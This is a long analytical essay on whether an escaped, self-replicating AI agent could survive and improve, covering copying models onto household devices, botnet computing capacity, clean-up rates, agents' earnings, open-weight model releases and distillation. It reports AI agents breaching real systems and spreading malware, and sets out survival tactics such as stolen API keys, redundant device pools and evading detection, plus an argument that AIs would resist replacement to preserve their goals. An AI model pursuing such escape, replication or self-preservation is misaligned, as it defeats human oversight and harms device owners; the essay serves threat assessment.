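In one part of the study, Zhou and Freeman had instances of Qwen3.5-9B leave notes for their successors about which strategies had worked and which had failed. The Russian article *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) calls this a simulation of artificial evolution. The first generation succeeded in setting up inference 45 per cent of the time. Later generations, which had notes to read, succeeded 61 to 84 per cent of the time, according to Centrum.cz.

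The model's weights were the same in every generation, yet at the best rate its failures fell from 55 per cent to 16 per cent. So a population of identical copies can improve on the first one if the copies can pass on what they learn.

The gain was limited, though. The task was narrow, and a success rate can't rise above 100 per cent. An agent can also easily tell whether an inference server is running, so it knew which notes were worth keeping. Such notes help later copies avoid known mistakes but do little for a problem that no earlier copy has met. The study did not report a model of 9 billion weights completing the whole sequence, even with the notes available.

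### Two million devices, forty chips

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices under someone's remote control. At its peak, a botnet called Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman used Kimwolf to estimate what a large population of self-copying AI agents on household devices would amount to.

If it takes fifteen devices to hold one copy of Gemma4-26B-A4B, two million devices can hold about 133,000 copies. Each copy produces 0.39 tokens a second, so together they produce about 52,000 tokens a second. Anthropic estimates that this equals roughly 40 H100-equivalents, which implies that one H100 produces about 1,300 tokens a second. Forty H100s fill five ordinary eight-chip servers.

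So the number of copies is a poor measure of the computing power behind them. Each copy would need about three days to write 100,000 tokens, while a single H100 at the implied rate would produce as many in 77 seconds, spread over many simultaneous tasks. It takes 50,000 TV boxes to equal one H100, so an agent would gain as much from getting hold of one server with eight H100s as from infecting 400,000 boxes.

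The estimate is also generous. Tom's Hardware notes that the fifteen boxes benefited from sharing a local network. Devices in different homes would pass their results over the internet, fifteen times for each token. If every transfer took an extra tenth of a second, a token would take 4.1 seconds instead of 2.6, and the fleet would shrink to about 25 H100-equivalents. The constant traffic between devices would also make them easier to detect. However, a real replicator could look for better hardware than TV boxes, and it would not have to put a model on every device it controlled.

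Tom's Hardware is less convincing when it says that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years, even at 28 hours each. The copies would share that work. If every copy made another in 28 hours and none were lost, reaching two million would take 21 doublings, or about 25 days. Real growth would be slower, since copies have to find targets and some owners will unplug their devices, but the total labour would not prevent the spread.

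The 40 chips are the more important number for the question of improvement. A fleet of this kind might do real harm with stolen passwords or floods of traffic, which don't require the copies to run quickly, but it would be a very poor place to develop a better model. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that replication might take other forms. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes their descriptions of a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a model that breaks into data centres, and one that cheats people out of computing credits. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) makes clear that their experiments did not show replication through commercial data centres.

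### How security specialists received the study

The study followed a warning in September 2026 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI might within a year take over "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, found experts who doubted this was feasible, mainly because they thought models were too big to move efficiently and could not find enough computing power to run independently.

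The October study answers the first objection better than the second. It shows that a useful model can be split into pieces that run on very cheap hardware, but also that this hardware provides little computing power, which is close to what the sceptics said.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the study an interesting technical paper with some "vendor exaggeration". He thought running a small model on cheap televisions was no security crisis. His suspicion is understandable, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and the study warns about competing open-weight models. But the reported figures hardly look like salesmanship: 0.39 tokens a second, 40 chips and days to prepare one machine. Martin's complaint about exaggeration applies better to Amodei's warning about the entire internet than to the measurements.

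Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried. He was troubled by a worm that could improvise ways into devices and did not depend on a central service. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but not a prediction. She said in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that its likelihood is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

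Li's concern depends on a model that can both improvise attacks and run without GPUs, and no single experiment has yet shown both. Papernot's worm improvised its attacks but ran on GPUs, while the model on Anthropic's TV boxes ran without GPUs but did not attack anything. Combining the two is partly an engineering problem, and the speed measured on the boxes suggests it is a hard one. An attack that takes a model minutes on a GPU could take days on fifteen televisions, and the target may be patched or switched off in that time.

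### What happened outside the tests in 2026

O'Reilly's complaint about soft targets is somewhat weaker now, because AI agents have also broken into systems that nobody had set up for them to attack. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face's database in July 2026. In August, METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. One of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported.

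These incidents show that the most capable models can get into real computers without being told to, which is the second of the five steps. They don't show the third or fourth. No public account of them describes a model moving its own weights to an outside machine and running there.

SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three instances of the same Claude model, each with its own virtual machine, had to rewrite a shared program in different programming languages. Their goals conflicted, and they attacked one another with self-replicating malware. This suggests that agents may use self-replicating code to pursue ordinary goals, though here they spread a program they had written and did not copy themselves.

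The models that have broken into real organisations are closed, and their weights are kept on guarded servers. Open-weight models, which anyone can copy, have so far broken only into targets that researchers prepared. An escaped agent of the most worrying kind would therefore need either stolen frontier weights or an open-weight model as good at hacking as the closed models of mid-2026.

Nobody has publicly reported finding an agent that runs on its own weights outside a laboratory's control. That is stronger evidence against some kinds of agent than others. A fleet of models split across household devices would produce so much traffic that internet providers would probably have noticed it. A few copies on rented servers would look like any other customer's open-weight model, as long as the bills were paid and there were no visible attacks.

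## How many copies could it sustain, and what would stop the spread?

Segerie uses a price of $1 an hour for a GPU in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. At that price, an escaped agent that rents its machines can multiply only if each copy earns more than $24 a day. How fast it multiplies depends on how much each copy earns beyond its rent and on the cost of starting another. Suppose a hosting company wants a week's rent in advance, which is $168. A copy that earns $1.10 an hour saves $2.40 a day and needs 70 days to fund a second copy, while a copy that earns $2 an hour needs only a week. Both populations would grow exponentially, but the slower one would be fragile, because each confiscated payment would wipe out 70 days of a copy's savings.

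The amount of paid work available determines how many copies the agent could sustain. If the copies together earned $1 million a day, that income would support about 42,000 of them at $24 a day each.

One dollar an hour is also a low estimate for running a capable model. An agent that needed sixteen chips at that price would have to earn $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year. Several copies could share that bill, though, since one server can work on many tasks at once.

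### What agents have earned so far

Much of the public evidence on agents' earnings comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by letting them run businesses. In its main test, a model manages a simulated vending machine business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which includes adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

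In August 2026 Andon Labs published results from a simulated round in which three models ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is $1.28 an hour over a year. Even if all of it were profit, it would rent only one GPU at Segerie's price, with 28 cents an hour left over. A leading model probably needs more than one GPU, but a vending business needs the model for only a small part of the day, so one server might manage many businesses. The result therefore doesn't settle whether such an agent could support itself.

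Agents have done worse with real money. Futurism describes an experiment at a newspaper's offices in which one agent ran a vending kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. The business started with $1,000 and ruined itself by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

A more ambitious trial began in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop and the goal of making a profit, as KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

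The Retail Owners Institute's *When an AI agent opens a new store* put the shop's revenue at only $2,000 to date. But Pena (2026), in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, quotes co-founder Axel Backlund as saying in late April that the agent "is making a profit". Sales of $2,000 could hardly cover wages and rent, so he may have meant only that goods were selling for more than they cost. Backlund also said the agent could do each of the basic tasks but might lack something more strategic.

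Luna also had help that an escaped agent could not count on. People supplied the capital and the lease, and human employees greet customers and restock the shelves, as Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes. An escaped agent would have little reason to open a shop, though, because it could sell code or run frauds online without stock or staff. The retail experiments are therefore better evidence about whether agents can manage money over long periods than about how much they could earn. None of them shows an agent paying its own computing bill for months with money it earned unaided. A cryptocurrency wallet would let an agent take payments without a bank, but the agent would still have to find customers.

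### Competition from agents that have owners

A commenter on Segerie's post argued that ordinary companies would compete away the profit before an escaped agent could use it to sustain itself. If an agent can earn more than its computing costs, companies can keep the difference, so they will rent more machines and run more agents. This lowers the price of AI work and raises the price of computing until no profit is left.

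The standard economic argument shows that competition removes the surplus of a typical company, but not necessarily that of an escaped agent. Suppose a company pays $1 an hour for a GPU and 30 cents for staff, taxes and a return to its investors. Competition can push the price of an hour's work down to about $1.30, but not much lower for long. An escaped agent pays no staff, taxes or investors, so at that price it could keep 30 cents an hour after paying for the GPU and use it to grow.

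However, the agent might also have to pay middlemen to open accounts, lose deposits when hosts shut it down, and accept lower fees because it can't sign a contract. If these cost it more than 30 cents an hour, its population shrinks. If newer models do twice as much paid work in an hour, the escaped agent earns 65 cents an hour while they earn $1.30, and it can't pay for the GPU.

The August vending test showed price competition on a small scale. The three models could email one another, and GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it, Vending Times reports. Claude Opus 5 still ended the year with money in the bank. The test had only three sellers on one street, so it is weak evidence of how thin margins would become in a market that anyone can enter.

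The commenter's argument is strong for lawful work, especially if the agent's model grows old, but weaker for fraud and extortion, which lawful companies avoid. An escaped agent would still have criminal rivals, though. One expert interviewed by Live Science thought the more realistic near-term danger was human attackers using agents to speed up the cybercrime they already commit.

### Stolen computers and human sponsors

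An agent that steals its computing pays no rent, so falling prices for AI work can't bankrupt it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the preprint on Papernot's worm, puts the attacker's marginal cost per new infection at zero for this reason. The copies still lose machines when owners reboot, repair or replace them. To keep spreading, each copy must, on average, make more than one new copy before it loses its machine.

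Agents could also steal access to commercial models. Zhou and Freeman, whose warning NDTV quotes, expect that faster replicators might steal API keys, the codes that identify customers to a model provider. The customer then pays for the agent's computing until someone notices the bill and cancels the key.

A person might also pay the agent's costs because the agent is useful, or out of curiosity or conviction. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes Moltbunker, a proposed hosting service for agents, as probably a cryptocurrency scam, but calls it plausible that a working service of this kind will appear within a year. Andon Labs has in effect already sponsored an agent with $100,000, enough to rent a GPU at $1 an hour for more than eleven years.

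An agent with a sponsor could survive without earning anything. But it could not sustain many copies this way, because each additional copy would need more money from an existing or new sponsor, and any sponsor can stop paying. A few sponsors willing to keep paying would make the agent much harder to eliminate, but it would still have few copies.

### Copying against removal

For an agent on hijacked machines, the size of the population depends on how quickly copies spread and how quickly people remove them. Adding removal to the equation for levelling-off growth gives

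dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K) − mN

As before, N is the number of copies and K is the carrying capacity. Each copy makes new ones at rate b when targets are plentiful, and copies disappear at rate m.

While N is small, 1 − N/K is close to 1, so the population changes at a rate of about (b − m)N. It grows if b is greater than m and otherwise shrinks to nothing, however many vulnerable machines there are. A growing population uses up free capacity, which slows copying until new copies only replace lost ones. At that point b(1 − N/K) = m, so N = K(1 − m/b). The population therefore levels off below K, and far below it if m is nearly as large as b.

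In this example, K is 133,000, the number of fifteen-device copies that would fit on a botnet the size of Kimwolf. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time "of days". If an unhindered population doubles every three days, b is ln(2)/3, or 0.231 a day.

Removal rates are available for Mirai, malware that has taken over home routers, cameras and video recorders since 2016. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) followed infected customers of a European internet provider. When the provider quarantined customers and told them why, 92 per cent of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent when it did nothing. If infections disappear at a constant rate m, the share left after 14 days is e^(−14m), so m is 0.180 a day for the quarantined customers and 0.096 for the others.

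| Unhindered doubling time | Infections gone in 14 days | Early growth rate per day (b − m) | Population settles near |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 92% | 0.051 | 29,000 |
| 3 days | 74% | 0.135 | 78,000 |
| 7 days | 92% | −0.081 | 0 |
| 7 days | 74% | 0.003 | 3,800 |

With the faster clean-up, any population that takes more than about 3.8 days to double dies out. In the last row the agent only just survives, taking about eight months to double, and slightly better clean-up would wipe it out. For the model this K is based on, set-up alone would take an estimated 71 to 150 hours on such devices, so the agent could not double much faster than every three days unless its copies reused saved commands. Even the largest population in the table would have only about 23 H100-equivalents of computing power.

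### How far Mirai's clean-up applies to an AI agent

These figures come from small groups of 40 customers in quarantine and 43 whom the provider did not notify. A third group of 40 received only an email, which had no measurable effect. Quarantine blocked a customer's access to all but 41 approved sites until the customer filled in a form or asked staff for help, or until 30 days had passed.

The constant removal rate is a simplification, because infections disappeared quickly at first and then more slowly. In the group that received no warning, about 37 per cent were gone within an hour and half within 66 hours, whereas a constant rate of 0.096 a day would take a week to remove half. The total reached 60 per cent by day five but only 74 per cent by day 14. Between those days, the remaining infections disappeared at about 5 per cent a day, half the average rate in the table.

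Because of this pattern, an agent that needs days to set up a copy will lose many devices before the copy is running, but a copy that gets past the first few days will probably last longer than the equation implies. An agent could also target networks where infections last longer. On the same provider's business network, only 58 per cent of infections were gone in two weeks, and Çetin and colleagues suspect that this is because businesses switch their devices off less often.

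The figures also depend on a weakness of Mirai, which usually runs only in a device's working memory, so a restart removes it. Rebooting cleared the running malware from all seven devices that the researchers infected in their laboratory. An agent would have to store its weights somewhere, and could arrange for the device to reload them after a restart. The researchers warned that clean-up rates would change once malware could survive a restart. A case study from Claremont Graduate University (2025) describes BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of cheap off-brand devices, some of which already had a backdoor installed when they were sold. Restarting or resetting such a device might not help.

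Quarantine would also miss some infected homes. The provider relied on reports that covered only about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers could see. If quarantine sped up the removal of only a tenth of copies, the average removal rate would be 0.105 a day. With three-day doubling, the population would then settle near 73,000, compared with 78,000 without quarantine and 29,000 with full quarantine.

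Providers have little incentive to do more. About half of the quarantined customers phoned the help desk, and a few threatened to cancel their contracts. *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) reports a later trial with 177 customers, in which only 24 per cent of notified customers took all five recommended steps. Taking all five raised the probability of a successful clean-up by 32 per cent, and competing malware in the home lowered it by 54 per cent.

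But two other assumptions in the equation favour the agent. One is that a cleaned device immediately becomes available again. This was nearly true in the laboratory, where most rebooted devices caught Mirai again within an hour, one of them in under two minutes. But only 5 of 97 real customers were reinfected in the following five months, and Çetin and colleagues could not explain why. If cleaned devices mostly stay clean, K shrinks as clean-up goes on. At a population of 29,000, clean-up would remove about 5,300 copies a day, which is almost 79,000 devices if every device in a group is cleaned. At that rate, a pool of two million would be used up in less than a month. The population would peak and then fade away, unless shops kept selling new vulnerable devices.

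The other assumption is that a copy survives or disappears as a unit, but a model split over fifteen boxes stops when it loses any one of them. If each box drops out independently at the slower rate of 0.096 a day, a fifteen-box copy fails at a rate of 15 × 0.096 = 1.44 a day. It lasts about 17 hours on average, which is too short to set up a successor, so the population dies out in every row of the table.

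The agent could protect itself by keeping two boxes for each part of the model and replacing lost boxes once a day. A copy would then fail only if both boxes for any one part disappeared on the same day, which at the slower clean-up rate would happen on about 12 per cent of days. However, each copy would need thirty boxes, so K would be halved. With three-day doubling, the population would settle near 30,000, well below the 78,000 in the table but far from extinction. A fleet of split models could survive only if its copies were good at this kind of maintenance, and no experiment has tested whether they would be.

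Defenders can also reduce the number of targets. Britain bans manufacturers from selling connected devices with default passwords, and NDTV quotes Zhou and Freeman as recommending this measure more widely. In the equation, halving K only halves the final population, while raising m above b eliminates it. In practice, having fewer vulnerable devices would also lower b, because each new target would be harder to find.

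### How earlier botnets levelled off

A conventional computer worm can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines within minutes because it is small and needs no reasoning to spread, according to Tom's Hardware. At that speed, the copying rate b is so much higher than the removal rate m that removal hardly affects early growth, and the supply of vulnerable devices sets the limit. Even at its peak, the Kimwolf botnet held only a small fraction of the devices on the internet.

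Mirai's history is longer and fits the levelling-off curve fairly well. Çetin and colleagues counted 96 million infected addresses between January 2016 and April 2018, but this is a running total, inflated by devices whose addresses change, so it is a poor guide to how many were infected at once. Rodríguez and colleagues cite an earlier study's estimate of 1.2 million infected devices. During the clean-up trials, overall infection levels stayed roughly constant. At the provider in the study, which had several million customers, Mirai was visible at only about 150 addresses a day, and at fewer than 80 by the end of the experiment.

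Mirai did not die out after it levelled off. Symantec attributed 16 per cent of attacks on connected devices in 2018 to it, and IBM reported that its activity in the first quarter of 2019 was double that of 2018. This resembles the endemic virus that Segerie expects, although Mirai had human help. After its source code became public, the malware reached new kinds of network service and came to spread mainly through devices with default passwords on their web interfaces.

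An AI agent might find such routes without human programmers, given how well a small model coped with unfamiliar hardware in Anthropic's tests. Each new type of device would raise K, so the population could level off and then grow again even if the copies had not become more capable. Defenders could lower K again by fixing the weakness the agent exploited, as they do with ordinary malware, but manufacturers of cheap devices often never issue a fix.

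## How much would it gain from models that other people release?

A population of escaped agents that has stopped growing can still become more capable if someone else publishes a better model. An agent that runs its own weights would download the new model and run it with its old scaffold, prompts and memory. This takes no research, the download is usually free, and a company has already paid for the training.

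The developer can't take such a release back or improve its safeguards later, as the AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

An agent that rents a commercial model through an API can improve with even less effort, since it gets better on the day the provider upgrades the model. But the provider can also cut off its access, so open-weight releases matter more to an agent that has to keep running for a long time.

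### How far behind are open models?

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index. Its October 2025 estimate, listed in *Open-weight models*, was about three months.

The lag seems to be longer in hacking, which an escaped agent may need in order to get machines. AISI put this lag at four to seven months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, but in long simulated attacks it only matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

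Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind on AISI's tests. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking. The two organisations use different tests, so the later figure doesn't mean the gap has widened again.

The lag also depends on whether developers can see the test in advance. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), places the model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent, the same as Opus 4.8. On an unpublished test that involves rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 42 per cent, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and 78 for GPT-5.5.

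Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the unpublished test is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work. An escaped agent would face a lot of unfamiliar work, so it might trail by more than four months. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* describes GLM-5.2's agentic abilities as rivalling those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which looks too generous given CAISI's results.

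Even an accurate lag can understate how far open models are behind the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures lag as the time since a closed model first reached the open model's level. On the index it uses, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

Epoch AI's figures differ in a similar way. It found that open models were four months behind closed ones, with an average gap of 8 points. It also estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points takes almost seven months. This can happen because closed models improve in jumps, so an open model can match a fairly recent closed model while still scoring well below the newest.

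An agent that always switched to the best open model would therefore gain about 14 points a year, several months behind the frontier. The number of copies would make no difference, because a hundred copies can download the same file as a million. Suppose again that the length of the tasks leading models can handle doubles every six months. With a delay of four months, the agent could always handle tasks about 63 per cent as long as the frontier's, and with a delay of seven months, about 45 per cent as long. An agent that never changed its model would fall to 6 per cent of the frontier's task length after two years.

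Everyone else gets a newly released model on the same day as the agent, including its competitors for paid work and the people defending the systems it attacks. But defenders have to put the model to use before it protects those systems. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A new open model could help an escaped agent most when a fix is public but most computers don't have it yet.

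### Rounding the weights

The best open models need large machines. At 16 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 takes up about 1.5 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill nineteen of them. Quantisation reduces the memory needed by storing each weight less precisely.

A common method divides the weights into small blocks and chooses a range of allowed values for each block. Four bits can distinguish 16 values. If a block's weights lie between −0.8 and 0.7, the allowed values might be −0.8, −0.7, −0.6 and so on, and the program would store a weight of 0.237 as 0.2. Eight bits allow 256 values over the same range, which cuts the largest rounding error from 0.05 to about 0.003. A single very large weight widens the range for its block, which makes the rounding coarser for the other weights in it. Smaller blocks reduce this effect but use slightly more memory, because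 the program must store a range for each one.

The memory needed, in gigabytes, is the number of weights in billions multiplied by the bits per weight and divided by eight:

| Model | Weights | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB | 93 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | 3.4 GB |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 26 billion | 52 GB | 26 GB | 13 GB | 3.3 GB |

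At 4 bits, GLM-5.2's weights fit on five H100s instead of nineteen, though the model also needs some working memory for the text it is processing.

Rounding to 8 bits seems to reduce performance only slightly. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits because its developer, Z.ai, appears to do the same for its own customers. CAISI checked that the rounding had not done significant harm by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test.

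Those tests consist of short, separate questions, while an escaped agent must complete long sequences of steps. If rounding lowered the success rate of each step from 99 to 98.5 per cent, exam scores would barely change, but the chance of completing 100 steps in a row would fall from 37 to 22 per cent. Rounding to four bits also removes more precision than rounding to eight. Anthropic's experiment with television boxes showed that a 4-bit model can run on them, but not how much ability the model had lost through rounding.

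Rounding alone won't make the strongest open models small enough for cheap household devices. A method that rounds each weight separately needs at least one bit per weight, which allows only two possible values. Even at one bit, GLM-5.2 would take up 93 gigabytes, which is more than an H100 can hold and would require at least 24 television boxes with 4 gigabytes each.

Quantisation lets a model run in more places but doesn't make it smarter. It can still help indirectly, because the same memory can then hold a model with four times as many weights. Even with its weights rounded, the larger model may be better than the smaller, unrounded one.

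### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation gets more ability out of a small model by training it on a stronger one. In ordinary pretraining, a model predicts the next token of a text and then adjusts its weights towards the token that actually came next. In distillation, a stronger "teacher" gives its own probability for every possible next token, and the "student" adjusts towards all of these probabilities. A common measure of the student's error is

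L = −Σ p(teacher) × ln p(student)

where the sum runs over the possible tokens. Suppose the teacher gives three words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The error is 0.89, and it falls to its minimum of 0.80 when the student matches the teacher exactly. From the text alone, the student would have learned only which word came next. The teacher's probabilities also contain the information that the second word was a reasonable choice and the third a poor one.

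A trainer normally has to run the teacher to get the full set of probabilities, which requires the teacher's weights. If the teacher is closed, the trainer can instead collect many of its written answers and train the student on them as ordinary text.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that predicts the student's quality from the computing budget and how it is split between teacher and student. If a teacher already exists, distillation produces a better student than ordinary pretraining, up to an amount of computing that grows predictably with the student's size. But if someone wants only one student and would have to train the teacher first, ordinary pretraining is the better use of the computing budget.

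An escaped agent would be well placed to use distillation, because it could download a teacher model for free and would probably have too little computing power to reach the level at which ordinary pretraining catches up. But companies already publish small distilled models, and downloading one takes less computing power than distilling a new one. Doing its own distillation would make sense mainly for skills that no company has a reason to teach, such as installing a model on other people's television boxes. Records of GLM-5.2's successful runs would be obvious training material, but it is uncertain whether a much smaller model could learn to keep track of such a long task.

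The best-known example of distillation dates from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train several smaller models. In a table by Epoch AI, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scores 47 per cent on GPQA Diamond, and a model of the same size distilled from R1 scores 62 per cent. By May 2025, a model distilled from an updated R1 scored 61 per cent with only 8 billion weights. The distilled models learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, as R1 does, which would take a long time on hardware that produces 0.39 tokens a second.

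### Can a student outdo its teacher?

A student model that only imitates its teacher tends to pick up the teacher's mistakes too. It can do better if someone checks the teacher's answers before training. Suppose a teacher solves a type of maths problem 40 per cent of the time. If it tries each problem ten times, it will get at least one correct answer on 99 per cent of them. A student trained only on the correct attempts might solve more than 40 per cent on its first try. A student can also combine the strengths of several teachers.

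Both methods have limits. If the teacher never solves a problem, the student has no correct attempt to learn from, and many useful tasks, such as staying hidden for a year, can't be checked quickly. Distillation is therefore a good way to make smaller versions of strong models, but a weak way to surpass the strongest model available.

Some people suspect that open models depend on training on the outputs of closed ones. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. GPT-5.5 came out less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2, which would have been enough time for some post-training on GPT-5.5's answers but hardly enough for pretraining.

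If open developers do rely heavily on closed models' answers to train their own, they will find it hard to overtake closed companies, which could lengthen the lag by guarding their outputs better. Otherwise, the lag depends more on money, chips and technique, and could disappear. An escaped agent that relied on open releases would be subject to the same lag, whether it grew or shrank.

### What fits on one graphics card

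In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, could run models as good as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

More recent scores fit that range. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9 on the Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. The best closed model had reached that level eleven months earlier. The score's margin of error runs from about 141 to 151, so the lag could be from about three months to more than a year. At 4 bits, the weights would take up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming graphics card.

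At that time the best open model in the same table, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148.2. An agent that moved from a rack of data-centre chips to one gaming card would therefore have lost only 3.3 points, or less than three months of progress at the usual rate. Anthropic expects small models to catch up further by the end of 2026, but small models' failures at long installations suggest that such an agent would lose more than the index implies.

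### Who makes the improvements?

Segerie expected an escaped agent's progress to come mainly from the open-source community. Within that community, the large jumps in ability come from companies that pretrain new models, while volunteers, universities and small firms mostly make existing models cheaper to run or adapt them to particular tasks.

The difference between the two is pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so one chip would need about 460 years. At $1 an hour, that would cost about $4 million, not counting failed experiments, data or staff. The Kimwolf botnet, which Anthropic estimates is equivalent to 40 H100s, would need more than eleven years.

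Smaller groups can still add a lot once those weights exist. A university-led group built s1-32B from the Qwen model that scores 47 per cent on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's table, and s1-32B scores 60 per cent. Other groups widen the choice of hardware. Clark reports in *Import AI 432* that the start-up Exo Labs joined a small Nvidia machine, which processed the prompt, to an Apple desktop, which generated the answer. Together they were 2.8 times as fast as the Apple desktop alone.

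Clark also describes prototype malware from the security company Dreadnode that uses a small language model already installed on some new Windows computers, instead of bringing its own. The prototype needed some guidance, and most computers have neither such a model nor a chip fast enough to run one.

So if an escaped agent could rely only on volunteers, it would get cheaper to run and better at particular tasks, but it would eventually exhaust the improvements that the last big release made possible.

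### If the companies stopped releasing weights

Companies release weights for commercial reasons, and those reasons can change. CAISI reports that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026. Investors paying that much may eventually want the company to charge for its best models. Alibaba has already offered some of its Qwen models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through an API, while releasing others openly.

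An escaped agent would lose little if one company stopped releasing open models. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9. If Moonshot had kept its model closed, the best open model would have scored 1.7 points lower, a difference of about six weeks of progress. To cut off the agent's supply of new models, all the leading open developers would have to stop releasing them.

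If they all did, the agent would be left with the last model released and would fall about 14 points further behind the frontier each year. Starting from 8 points behind, it would be 22 points behind after one year and 36 after two. Twenty-two points is roughly the gap between GPT-5.5 and o1-mini, an OpenAI model from September 2024. The agent could try to slow this by paying for access to closed models and training on their answers, as long as the providers didn't notice.

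A general stop to open releases doesn't look close. Axios reports that Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, has said his company will probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of 2026. Governments could force a stop, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing closed models reportedly doesn't cover open ones. The article also gives a reason to keep releases open, which is that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

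### Would an agent agree to be replaced?

A better model helps an agent only if the agent is willing to switch to it. The usual view is that it would be. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that you can probably better achieve whatever you want by making yourself smarter.

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disagrees in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He starts from the standard reasons for people to fear a more capable AI: high ability can go with any goal, almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and nobody knows how to make sure that a system has the goal its maker intended. He argues that these reasons apply equally when the maker is itself an AI, because a stronger AI with different goals would be a rival to the weaker one that created it.

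Giving the successor the same training target doesn't solve the problem. In Salib's example, people reward an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal because bending metal earned the reward. It then trains a more capable successor on the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. By the original AI's standards, the successor wastes metal. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests where keys were scarce. When they put it in a setting with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

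He thinks an AI will find it easiest to see the risk in improving itself, harder to actually do it, and hardest to make sure that a successor keeps its goals. An AI would then understand the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it knew how to preserve its goals. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the decision is up to the AIs.

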